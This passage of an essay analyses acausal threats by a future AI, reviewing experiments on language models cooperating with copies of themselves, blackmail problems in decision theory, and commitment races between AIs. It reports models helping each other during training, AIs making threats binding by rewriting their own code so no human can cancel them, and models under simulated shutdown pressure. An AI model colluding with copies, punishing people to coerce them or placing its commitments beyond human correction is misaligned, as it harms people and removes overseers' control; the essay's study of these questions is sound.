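A benevolent AI would readily keep a promise to revive the people who helped it, because it would want to revive them anyway. But it would also want to revive everyone else, so the promise would give people no reason to help. To create an incentive, the AI would have to leave people dead for not helping, even though reviving them would do them good. For someone who badly wants to live again, that amounts to punishment. A milder policy would be to revive everyone but start with the helpers.

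None of this gives Anna a reason to help, because she doesn't want to be revived. In the formula, x equals y for her, however accurately she foresees the AI's policy. An AI that wanted her help would have to offer her something else, such as a promise to leave her dead.

### Tests on language models

A future AI would have an acausal reason to punish people only if it treated their choices as linked to its own. Researchers have begun testing whether language models reason this way, usually by having them play games against opponents similar to themselves.

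In the most detailed test, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one between two copies of a program. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, for X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

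Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

Many of the models wrote out the calculation behind their choice. It treated the score s as the chance that the other player would reach the same decision, and otherwise counted the other player as defecting. Cooperating is then worth 2s. Defecting is worth 1, because the other player defects either way, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. The earlier figure of 75% for an imperfect copy assumed that an opponent who didn't match your choice would do the opposite. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5, the 50% threshold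 dropped to 20%, and three of the five models they retested cooperated almost every time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about maximising their own points and rarely about the players' combined score. This suggests that they cooperated because they expected to earn more points that way, rather than out of kindness. An AI that punished people for refusing would need to reason in much the same way. But the prompt had told the models to maximise their own points, so their reasoning doesn't show what goals they would have without that instruction.

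The models were also bad at judging whether the link was real. Kundu and colleagues told some of them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which couldn't be evidence of anything. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B took this into account, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku treated the random scores much like the others. The people in Naito and Shirado's experiments made a similar mistake when they took one box for an AI predictor that didn't exist.

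The results also changed when the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference instead of similarity. Claude Haiku then defected at every score, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Cooperation was also less common with more players. In a three-player game, Gemma and DeepSeek never cooperated more than 42% of the time. Roko's AI would be trying to influence thousands or millions of people, none of whom had been given a similarity score.

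Other experiments measured similarity or cooperation without announcing a score. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, and found more cooperation between models whose internal representations were more alike. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models play competitive games in much the same way but differ 48-fold in how often they cooperate. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability. We therefore may not be able to infer much about how cooperative a future AI will be from knowing that it will be highly intelligent.

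Models also express preferences about decision theory when asked. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test of early-2026 models, found that they take one box and smoke, the combination that functional decision theory (FDT) recommends. "Thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability. More recently, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 answers out of 100. More capable models also tend to favor CDT less. If this trend continues, advanced AIs may be the kind that could carry out an acausal threat, though the same theories might also advise against making one.

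Training can have the opposite effect. The main experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* trained the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. It used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well. For each prompt, the trainers collected 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

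This scoring rewards defection. Two players got 1 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player lost 1. If 8 of the 16 answers cooperate, each of those meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages (7 − 8) / 15 ≈ −0.07. Each defector averages 8 × 2 / 15 ≈ 1.07. All 16 would have scored 1 if they had all cooperated, but the training favours the defectors in any mixed group.

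After 70 rounds of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT was the correct theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers switched from EDT to CDT and only 2 switched the other way. Before the training it never said that cooperating with a copy was irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times out of 20. The trainers warn that they made the set-up unrealistically simple so that the effect would be easy to detect, and that further training might easily reverse it. Still, the result shows that training a model for something else can change its views on decision theory, so we can't assume that an AI that gains the power to revive people will reason as today's models do.

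Even when a model cooperates, the reason is often unclear. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses recent incidents in which OpenAI models helped each other during training, often reducing their own chances of success. The models might have cared about the group, shared the same goals, or just found it easy to guess what a near-duplicate would do. These explanations make different predictions. A model that cares about its group should keep helping a copy whose rewards conflict with its own, whereas one that helps only because they share goals should stop.

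To separate such motives, Perrault and Wilder put models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to pay for its upkeep and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. They found that the models cooperated for substantially different reasons. They warn that small changes in framing can dramatically change a model's behaviour, so the results may not carry over to new situations.

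An AI deciding whether to punish Anna would be in a very different situation from the models in the similarity experiments. Those models chose at the same time as their opponents, and each could gain by cooperating. The AI would already know what Anna had chosen, and would have to give something up to hurt her. Anna also isn't a copy of the AI, and she knew almost nothing about how it would decide.

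## Should someone who counts correlated choices give in to a threat?

An AI gains from threatening people only if some of them give in. If it can tell in advance who would give in, its targets have a reason to be people who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument with a case called mechanical blackmail.

### A letter from a blackmailer

A blackmailer knows a secret that would cost you and her $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it online unless you wire her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. She wants the money but doesn't want the secret to come out, so she starts the program only when she predicts that you will pay, and her predictions are always right. You learn by letter that the program is running.

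With the letter in your hand, the choice looks simple:

- Pay: lose $1,000
- Refuse: lose $1,000,000

A causal decision theorist pays, because paying stops the program. An evidential decision theorist pays too. She has already learned that the program is running, so refusing would be very bad news. The blackmailer can predict this reasoning and therefore knows that both are safe to threaten.

A functional decision theorist compares two rules for responding to such a letter, and lets the blackmailer's prediction vary with the rule:

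- Rule "pay": a 100% chance of a letter, so she loses $1,000
- Rule "refuse": a 0% chance of a letter, so she loses nothing

She therefore refuses, and the blackmailer, who foresees this, never starts the program. To get the same result, causal and evidential decision theorists would pay for a binding commitment to refuse if they were offered one before the blackmailer made her prediction.

The general argument goes like this:

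1. A threatener profits only when the target gives in, and carrying out a threat usually costs her something.
2. If she can predict people's responses, she will mostly threaten those who would give in.
3. People who would refuse therefore receive fewer threats.
4. Refusing costs them something only when a threat arrives anyway.
5. If that happens rarely enough, they lose less in total than people who give in.

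It would be even better to look like someone who refuses and then quietly pay the few blackmailers who come, but only if they couldn't predict this. A good predictor would treat you as someone who pays.

Evidential decision theorists are also vulnerable to a trick that involves no threat. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends a message asking for $100 million, but only if either there is a scandal or the AI will pay, but not both.

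If the AI reads the message and pays, there is no scandal. If it refuses, there is one. An evidential decision theorist would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so she pays, although paying can't prevent a scandal. In millions of dollars, the average losses are:

- Pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- Refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse. So a person who counts every correlation is easier to exploit here than one who counts only those that depend on her own decision procedure.

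### A blackmailer who studied you earlier

In Soares and Fallenstein's counterfactual blackmail problem, a researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and a trading AI at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after release, and only a $100 million payment can disarm it. She has the AI's source code and releases the virus only if she is quite sure the AI will pay.

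The structure is the same as before, but the demand is two-thirds of the threatened harm instead of a thousandth. This makes refusing attractive even against a poor predictor. If AIs that give in are always threatened, a policy of refusing is better as long as fewer than two-thirds of the AIs that refuse are threatened.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an engineer should build a trading AI that refuses to pay, but once the virus has been released, the AI should pay. The advice changes over time, as it did for the program about to be copied. Choosing a policy before looking at the evidence removes this conflict.

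A causal decision theorist won't always resolve in advance never to pay, even when it has the chance. In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher has only a copy of the AI's original code, and after she takes the copy, the AI can rewrite itself so that it can't pay. A causal AI won't do this. It reasons that the rewrite has no effect on the old copy, so the researcher's prediction will be the same either way, and if the threat comes, an AI that can't pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. It might even spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A logical decision theorist rewrites itself, because the copy runs the same reasoning and would reach the same conclusion.

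An AI that had only Anna's old letters would be in a similar position to this researcher. If Anna resolves tonight never to give in to threats, her resolution could affect the AI's prediction only on a logical view, and only if the letters show enough of how she thinks for the AI to work out that she would one day make it.

### How good does the prediction have to be?

Let D be the demand and H the harm threatened. Let p be the chance of receiving the threat for someone who would pay, and r the chance for someone who would refuse. If threateners always follow through, paying costs p × D on average and refusing costs r × H. Refusing is better when

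r / p < D / H

In mechanical blackmail, D / H is 0.001. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, and wrongly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so a functional decision theorist refuses. She refuses even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% for this second case, which must be a slip.)

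Some threateners make no predictions, or don't care what they predict. Suppose a fraction u threaten everybody, and the rest predict people's responses with accuracy R and threaten only those they expect to pay. Then

p = u + (1 − u)R

r = u + (1 − u)(1 − R)

The table shows how large the demand has to be, as a share of the threatened harm, before refusing is the better policy.

| Accuracy of prediction | Nobody threatens regardless | 10% threaten regardless | 50% threaten regardless |
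|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 11% | 51% |
| 90% | 11% | 21% | 58% |
| 60% | 67% | 72% | 88% |

Refusing is worthwhile in most of these cases when the demand is $100 million, but in none of them when it is $1,000. Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore doesn't advise refusing every threat. When the demand is small and the harm is enormous, it advises refusing only if blackmailers almost never threaten people who would refuse. In mechanical blackmail, refusing isn't worthwhile if more than one blackmailer in a thousand threatens everybody, even with a perfect predictor.

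### Telling a threat from a trade

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss how an artificial general intelligence might protect itself from blackmail by publicly changing its goals so that it would hate to pay. They point out that it would first need to know what counts as blackmail. A barista who won't hand over a latte without $3.95 is also withholding something until the customer pays, so someone who refused every offer of the form "do this or you'll be worse off" couldn't buy coffee.

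*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, because a deal leaves both sides better off than if the threat is carried out. So to tell them apart, we need a baseline, meaning an account of what would have happened otherwise. Several baselines are possible, and the choice between them can change whether a case counts as extortion.

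| Baseline | It is a threat if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The other party had never existed | you would have been better off without them | a noisy neighbour makes you worse off even if he isn't trying to get money from you |
| The other party knew you would never pay | they would then have left you alone | someone has to work out what they would have done |
| Everybody kept to the accepted norms | they propose to do something the norms forbid | people disagree about norms, and a boycott for fair treatment may break them |

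Suppose your neighbour plays loud music, which bothers you as much as losing $20 would, and offers to stop for $10. With the same noise and the same price, this offer could be a trade or a threat. If he loves loud music and would play it even if you never paid, the offer is a trade, and you do better by being known as someone who pays, since you lose $10 instead of putting up with the noise. If he dislikes the music and plays it only to collect the money, the offer is a threat, because he would stop once he knew that you never pay.

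The most useful baseline for deciding how to respond is the one where the other party knows you would never pay, because it follows from the inequality above. If the neighbour would play his music regardless, r equals p, and refusing can be the better policy only if he asks for more than avoiding the noise is worth to you. This baseline also shows why the same theory can recommend refusing a blackmailer and keeping a bargain.

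Yudkowsky and Soares make the second point with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists see no reason to pay once they are in the city, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them behind. A functional decision theorist pays, because people who would pay are usually rescued. The sums are the same as in mechanical blackmail, but here it helps to be known as someone who pays.

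Hard bargaining falls somewhere in between. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who get $100 if they can agree how to split it and nothing if they can't. One has changed its goals so that it would hate to get less than $80. The other would do better to accept the remaining $20 than to get nothing, but an agent known to accept $20 gives others a reason to change their goals in the same way.

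If you think an even split is fair, you could accept the $20 with a probability just below 5/8. The other agent would then expect slightly less than 5/8 × $80 = $50, so it would have done better to ask for half. You would still get the $20 more often than not. Both agents have to know the policy, though, and the 5/8 depends on what you consider fair.

### Refusing after the threat has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anybody. Schwarz thinks that refusing would be insane. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse rarely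 receive such threats, but Schwarz objects that this victim has already received one.

The theory recommends refusing here only if the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she must threaten fewer than one in a million of those people. Schwarz's objection still stands, because it is about what to do in the rare case where one of them is threatened.

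Yudkowsky and Soares often say that people who follow their theory do better than others. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom we compare. Suppose 10,000 people would pay in mechanical blackmail and 10,000 would refuse, and the blackmailer threatens 0.09% of the refusers by mistake. All the payers get blackmail letters and lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Nine refusers get letters and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total. The refusers do better as a group, but the payers do better among people who face the choice.

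One defender argued in the comments that with a perfect predictor, nobody who would refuse ever gets a letter, so such a case can't count against the theory. With an imperfect predictor, the defender said, some refusers do get letters, but too few to outweigh the benefit of refusing. Schwarz had the imperfect case in mind and accepted that selfish people who refuse often do better on average. He thinks a fairer test of a theory is how well people do in each situation, however they got into it.

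William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a higher-stakes case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to your choice.

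FDT recommends taking the left box. Beforehand, a policy of taking the left box has a one in a trillion trillion chance of ending in a horrible death, while a policy of taking the right one almost certainly costs $100. The left box is therefore better unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing about $10^26. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill argues that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one, and that any decent decision theory should respect this.

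Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied that the theory looks bad only because we are considering the one case where an excellent gamble failed. Someone who bets with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor and loses may wish she hadn't bet, but the bet was a good one. Demski thinks a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it, and that a theory should be judged by the odds in that account.

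Unlike a gambler, who can't take back her bet after the dice have fallen, the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box. A defender could answer that only someone who would take the left box even after seeing the bomb gets such good odds. That explains why she might want to become such a person, but it gives her little reason to take the left box if she never became one.

Two commenters on MacAskill's critique reached a similar conclusion about people who care only about themselves. One pointed out that such a person would want to bind herself to the left box before opening her eyes. The other answered that she could fairly say she had made no binding commitment and now had every reason to take the right box, and they agreed that this would be rational for her. Schwarz's verdict on the $1 demand also seems right for such a person. She should pay if she has made no commitment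 and cares only about what happens to her from now on.

### Good commitments and good choices

MacAskill suggests that FDT is mostly about a different question from its rivals. Causal and evidential decision theory are about which acts are right, while many of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments are about which way of making decisions serves a person best over her life. If we use causal reasoning to judge both, we can say that a disposition to refuse threats is good to have even though each refusal is the wrong act. MacAskill compares this to a utilitarian who does more good by keeping promises automatically than by weighing the consequences each time.

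Demski thinks this clarifies the disagreement without resolving it. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet blackmailers would choose to stop following her theory, while a functional decision theorist would choose to keep following hers. Demski counts this in favour of functional decision theory, because people who follow the best decision theory should have reason to keep following it. MacAskill replies that how well a person does by following a theory depends on the world she lives in. In a society that burned functional decision theorists at the stake, she would do better with any other theory.

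Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what people do and not on how they decide. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Both critics think the claim assumes what it is supposed to prove, because a causal decision theorist wouldn't call Newcomb's problem fair. In her view, what she gets also depends on what is already in the box, which she can't change.

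Schwarz suggests that someone can also get the benefits of refusing by caring about not giving in. Someone with enough pride would rather suffer the harm along with the blackmailer than submit. In mechanical blackmail, if she would mind submitting itself more than losing $999,000, refusing is her best act even by causal standards. Blackmailers who know this will leave her alone.

This is the change that Miller and colleagues expect an artificial general intelligence to consider making to itself. It removes the conflict between the disposition and the act, because refusing now gives her something she values. But that much pride is hard to acquire on purpose, and she would refuse even in cases where paying is the right choice under FDT. If half of all blackmailers threatened everybody, she would ruin herself about half the time to avoid losing $1,000.

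### Which correlations should count?

Functional decision theory (FDT) also faces objections because it requires an agent to ask what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer than it actually does. Schwarz points out that this means supposing that a mathematical truth is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from that. For example, it would follow that if FDT told people to take both of Newcomb's boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain $1,000,000.

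It is also unclear how much else should change along with FDT's answer. In one of Schwarz's examples, you are deciding whether to have children. Having them would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's answer were not to have children, he probably wouldn't have had you. So under FDT you should have children and be miserable, seemingly to secure your own birth, which has already happened.

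A commenter objected that the case is inconsistent, because your father would have been miserable too, and so would his father. Somebody must have started the chain for another reason. Schwarz answered that the argument requires only a good chance that your father reasoned as you do. That seems enough to make the advice odd, even if such a family would be very unusual.

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows a minus. If its users read the minus sign as a plus, it does the same sums as our calculators, but if they read it as we do, it calculates something different. Nothing inside the machine determines whether it runs the same procedure as ours, yet under FDT a person's choice could depend on whether it does.

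Demski accepts that this is a serious difficulty, but thinks every theory faces some version of it. CDT also needs someone to supply a map of what depends on what, and an AI that could prove facts about its own program would have trouble imagining itself acting differently. Demski adds that in some simple games we can list every possible position and its probability, and so find the best policy without supposing anything impossible.

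Mechanical blackmail is almost such a game. To decide whether to refuse, you need to know how often blackmailers threaten people who would pay and how often they threaten people who would refuse. You also need to know what the blackmailer's prediction is based on, but you don't need a general theory of what would follow if mathematics were different.

A blackmailer who chose targets only by nationality might threaten all English people and no Scots. An English person who refused would then get as many threats as one who paid, so she should pay, just as a functional decision theorist takes both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction only on bowling scores. MacAskill thinks cases like this undermine the theory, because most real predictions are based on facts like these. But paying is sensible when refusing would not prevent the threat.

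### A threat over refusing revival

Unlike the people in these cases, Anna has received no letter. She can only guess that a future AI might punish people who refused to be revived. A person who would pay the blackmailer loses $1,000 only if a letter comes, but to give in, Anna would have to accept preservation now, whether or not such an AI ever exists.

It also matters whether a hostile AI is making a threat. The most useful baseline for judging this is what the AI would do if it knew that nobody would ever give in. An AI that wants people from her century for research would revive her anyway, so it isn't making a threat, and she can't deter it by refusing or satisfy it by giving in. An AI that punishes refusers only because it expects some people to give in is making a threat, and it would have no reason to adopt this policy if it expected everyone to refuse.

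Suppose Anna thinks a hostile revival would be 20 times as bad as a good one would be good, so L is 20G. In the earlier example of 1,000 futures, staying revivable is worth 90G − 200G = −110G. Declining preservation and leaving few records is worth G − 40G = −39G, which is better by 71G.

Now add AIs that punish people for declining. Suppose they would torment Anna in 5 more futures if they expected people like her to give in, but in only 1 more if they expected people like her to refuse. Her options are worth:

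- Give in and stay revivable: −110G
- Refuse, when they expected her to give in: −39G − 100G = −139G
- Refuse, when they expected her to refuse: −39G − 20G = −59G

A functional decision theorist compares giving in, which is worth −110G, with refusing when the AIs expect her to refuse, which is worth −59G, so she refuses. An evidential decision theorist also refuses. She would have paid the blackmailer, but only because she had already learned from the letter that the program was running. Anna has learned nothing like that, so refusing is still evidence that the AIs will expect her to refuse.

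A causal decision theorist's choice depends on what she thinks the AIs will expect. If she thinks they will expect her to give in, she gives in, because −110G is better than the −139G she would get by refusing. If she thinks they will expect her to refuse, she refuses, because −59G is better than the −110G she would get by giving in. Either belief can be self-fulfilling, but she would be better off with the second. She can causally influence what the AIs will expect, for example by writing down that she won't give in to threats and why.

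The objection that it is too late to avoid the threat doesn't apply to Anna yet. Schwarz's victim can't choose to have no blackmailer, and the person facing the bomb can't choose an empty box, but Anna may still be able to affect whether anyone has a reason to threaten her. On MacAskill's view too, it could be right for her to become someone who refuses. If somebody built such an AI and announced its policy, her situation would be much more like that of the person with the letter, and the critics' arguments for giving in would apply to her.

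The result also depends on the AIs' policy responding to how people like Anna reason. If an AI set one policy for millions of people, her reasoning would barely affect it. If it would torment her in the same 5 extra futures however she reasoned, refusing would be worth −139G, and she should give in whichever theory she follows. On these numbers, refusing is better only if punishing AIs add fewer than 71 / 20, or about 3.6, hostile futures in 1,000 even when they expect her to refuse. The true number is probably far lower, since an AI would rarely gain anything by punishing people for refusing resurrection.

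## When does a policy of ignoring threats fail?

Refusing works against a blackmailer who studies her victims and leaves alone those who wouldn't pay. It can fail if she commits to threatening everyone, however they would respond. Refusing then no longer prevents the threat, and anyone who learns of her commitment has a reason to pay. She is using the same strategy as a victim who commits to refusing. If both sides do this, they can end up with the outcome each most wanted to avoid.

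### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences gain by making commitments before they learn what others have committed to. They therefore hurry, and may bind themselves to demands that can't all be met.

The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing something worth 10. Each can settle for a reasonable share or hold firm and insist on 9. If both hold firm, they fight. A's payoff comes first:

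| | B settles | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A settles | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| A holds firm | 9, 1 | −50, −50 |

If A finds out that B has irrevocably committed to holding firm, A gets 1 if it settles and −50 if it doesn't, so it settles and B gets 9. Each AI therefore does better if it commits first and the other finds out.

The danger is that both commit before either finds out. Let p be A's probability that B will settle:

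- Hold firm: 9p − 50(1 − p) = 59p − 50
- Settle: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

Holding firm is better than settling when p, the probability that the other side will settle, is above 51/55, or about 93%. If A is 95% sure that B will settle, holding firm is worth 6.05 to A and settling is worth 4.8. If B is just as sure about A, they both commit and each loses 50, even though both did the arithmetic correctly.

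An agent commits "first" if it doesn't know about the other's commitment when it makes its own, regardless of which came earlier in time. An AI can put itself second by thinking too much, because working out what a rival will probably do is one way of learning about the rival's commitments. The AI is therefore under pressure to commit before it has thought the matter through.

AIs that only want to defend themselves can get into the same trouble. Kokotajlo imagines two that each resolve to punish bullies heavily but disagree about what counts as bullying. One thinks a fair deal is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

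Suppose A and B are sharing 10 units of energy, and A can use all 10 but B can use only 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, since 5 × 5 = 25 is the largest product available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, which is two-thirds of each one's maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, together they insist on 11.67 units when there are only 10, and they go to war because each sees the other as the bully.

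People threaten each other too, but it seldom ends this badly, partly because people find it hard to bind themselves to carrying out a threat. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. Her parents could wait until she gave up, but an AI might make a threat like that binding by rewriting its own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that other parties may believe such a commitment only if no human can cancel it. That gives people a reason to hand more control to AIs, but doing so removes the person who could have corrected a mistake.

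### Why updateless choice doesn't remove the problem

An updateless agent seems to have no reason to rush into commitments, because it can wait until a situation arises and then work out what it would have committed to. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this prevents some foolish commitments, such as those an agent makes only because it hasn't thought of a good compromise.

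But the agent still has to decide how much its behaviour should depend on the other side's. If it settles whenever B holds firm, it avoids every fight, but if B foresees this, B will hold firm and take 9. An agent that holds firm whatever B does can't be exploited this way, but if two updateless agents both choose that policy, they are back in the game of chicken, each having committed without knowing the other's choice.

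An updateless agent can take in any information, because it decides beforehand which of its acts may depend on what it learns. But it makes that decision using its initial beliefs, which can be wrong. An AI whose early experience was with timid counterparts may put p at 95% and hold firm, then meet another AI that holds firm because it had the same sort of past. The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

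Cooperation is easier to reach in the prisoner's dilemma than in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that can read each other's code can both adopt the rule "cooperate if your code is the same as mine", and this works even for causal decision theorists. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In chicken, each player most wants the other to back down, so being willing to cooperate doesn't settle which deal they cooperate on.

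A common answer is that a sensible agent should demand a fair share and reject unfair offers. DiGiovanni objects that choosing this policy doesn't make your counterpart choose it too. Two agents can both follow functional decision theory and still describe the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence and take different shortcuts in their reasoning, which makes them much less closely linked than two calculators doing the same sum. You also can't assume that the other agent will adapt to your policy. You aren't adapting to theirs because you don't want to be exploited, and they may have reasoned the same way.

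Yudkowsky has proposed a way to limit the damage when two agents disagree about what is fair. Besides the deal it considers fair, each agent offers a series of fallback deals that get worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent. They should eventually find a deal they both accept, and neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

DiGiovanni objects that one side may refuse to take part. A hostile AI might be confident that a friendly one will back down from a real fight, and might worry that the friendly one would demand more once failure did less harm. The friendly AI could promise not to demand more, but it would then have to prove how it would have behaved if the hostile AI had stayed out, which is difficult.

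DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, because more agents would accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. I think this is right. The arguments above show that updateless agents could end up fighting, but they give no reason to think that most would.

### Could superintelligent agents solve it?

A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) doesn't need to rush to commit. It only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and it can think for as long as it likes before looking.

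Each side then commits to a demand, along with a graded punishment in case the demands overlap. Suppose both demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the share each side ends up with, then

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x)

which gives x = 47. They lose 6% of the pie between them and avoid a war. The rule is much less forgiving of larger overlaps. If both demanded 60%, the same formula would become x = 40 − 0.5 × (60 − x), leaving them with 20% each.

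The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AIs, describes in its April 2026 research agenda how two AIs could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of what they are dividing. Verifying the other's commitment takes time, so both could lock in their demands before either discovers that the two demands can't both be met.

Four days after the 2025 post proposed its solution, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in it. An agent could make an exception for opponents who became immovable without knowing that it would yield to them. The exception seems harmless, since it can't have encouraged those opponents to become immovable. But if enough agents adopt it, those who commit without knowing whether others will yield do best, which restarts the race to commit.

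A commenter on the post was optimistic for a different reason, arguing that refusing an immovable opponent punishes its earlier decision to become immovable, so agents who expect refusals will make that decision less often. The post's author came to think this might be the better argument, but was unsure whether a simple agent could foresee a more complicated agent's refusal. A simple agent that can't foresee the refusal won't be deterred from becoming immovable.

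Greater intelligence may not be enough by itself for AIs to reach agreement. A smarter AI finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat an equally improved copy of itself. Bargaining between superintelligences could be like playing against that copy, because as they get better at finding agreements, they might also get better at finding ways to get a little more.

The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore studies ways to make failure less harmful without settling who gets what. It calls these "safe Pareto improvements", meaning changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs that disagree about what is fair could still agree to simulate a war if talks break down, and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use such methods without prompting, but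 that an early, careless commitment could rule them out.

### Giving in some of the time

Another approach is to give in often enough to avoid most of the harm, but not often enough to make threats profitable. Yudkowsky described the idea in an online novel, and Mikhail Samin applied it to threats in the forum post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*.

The last section's rule of accepting $20 out of $100 just under 5/8 of the time was an example. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If you think $5 each is fair, and the proposer offers you $4 and keeps $6, you accept with a probability just under 5/6:

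- Proposer: just under 5/6 × 6 = $5
- You: just under 5/6 × 4 ≈ $3.33

The proposer would have done slightly better by offering $5. If the proposer keeps k dollars, where k is more than 5, you accept with a probability just under 5/k, so you accept even a $1 offer about 5/9 of the time. One commenter had considered accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, which would be 40% for the $4. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but it rejects many more offers.

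With a threat, the threatener should expect to do worse than if she had left you alone. As before, let g be what she gains if you give in and c what it costs her to follow through. If you give in with probability q, she expects q × g − (1 − q) × c. This is below zero when

q < c / (g + c)

The table applies this to a demand for $1,000 under threat of a $1,000,000 loss. The first row is mechanical blackmail, where revealing the secret would hurt the blackmailer as much as it would hurt you.

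| Cost to her of following through | Give in just under | Your average loss once threatened |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 99.9% of the time | about $2,000 |
| $1,000 | 50% | about $500,000 |
| $1 | 0.1% | about $999,000 |

In the first row, the mixed strategy has you almost always pay, and you are ruined only about once in a thousand threats. This meets much of Schwarz's complaint that refusing a trivial demand would be insane. But the threatener only just fails to profit, so she will threaten you anyway if she slightly overestimates your willingness to pay. A cautious person would therefore pay less often than the formula allows. When the threatener loses almost nothing by following through, the mixed strategy is nearly the same as always refusing.

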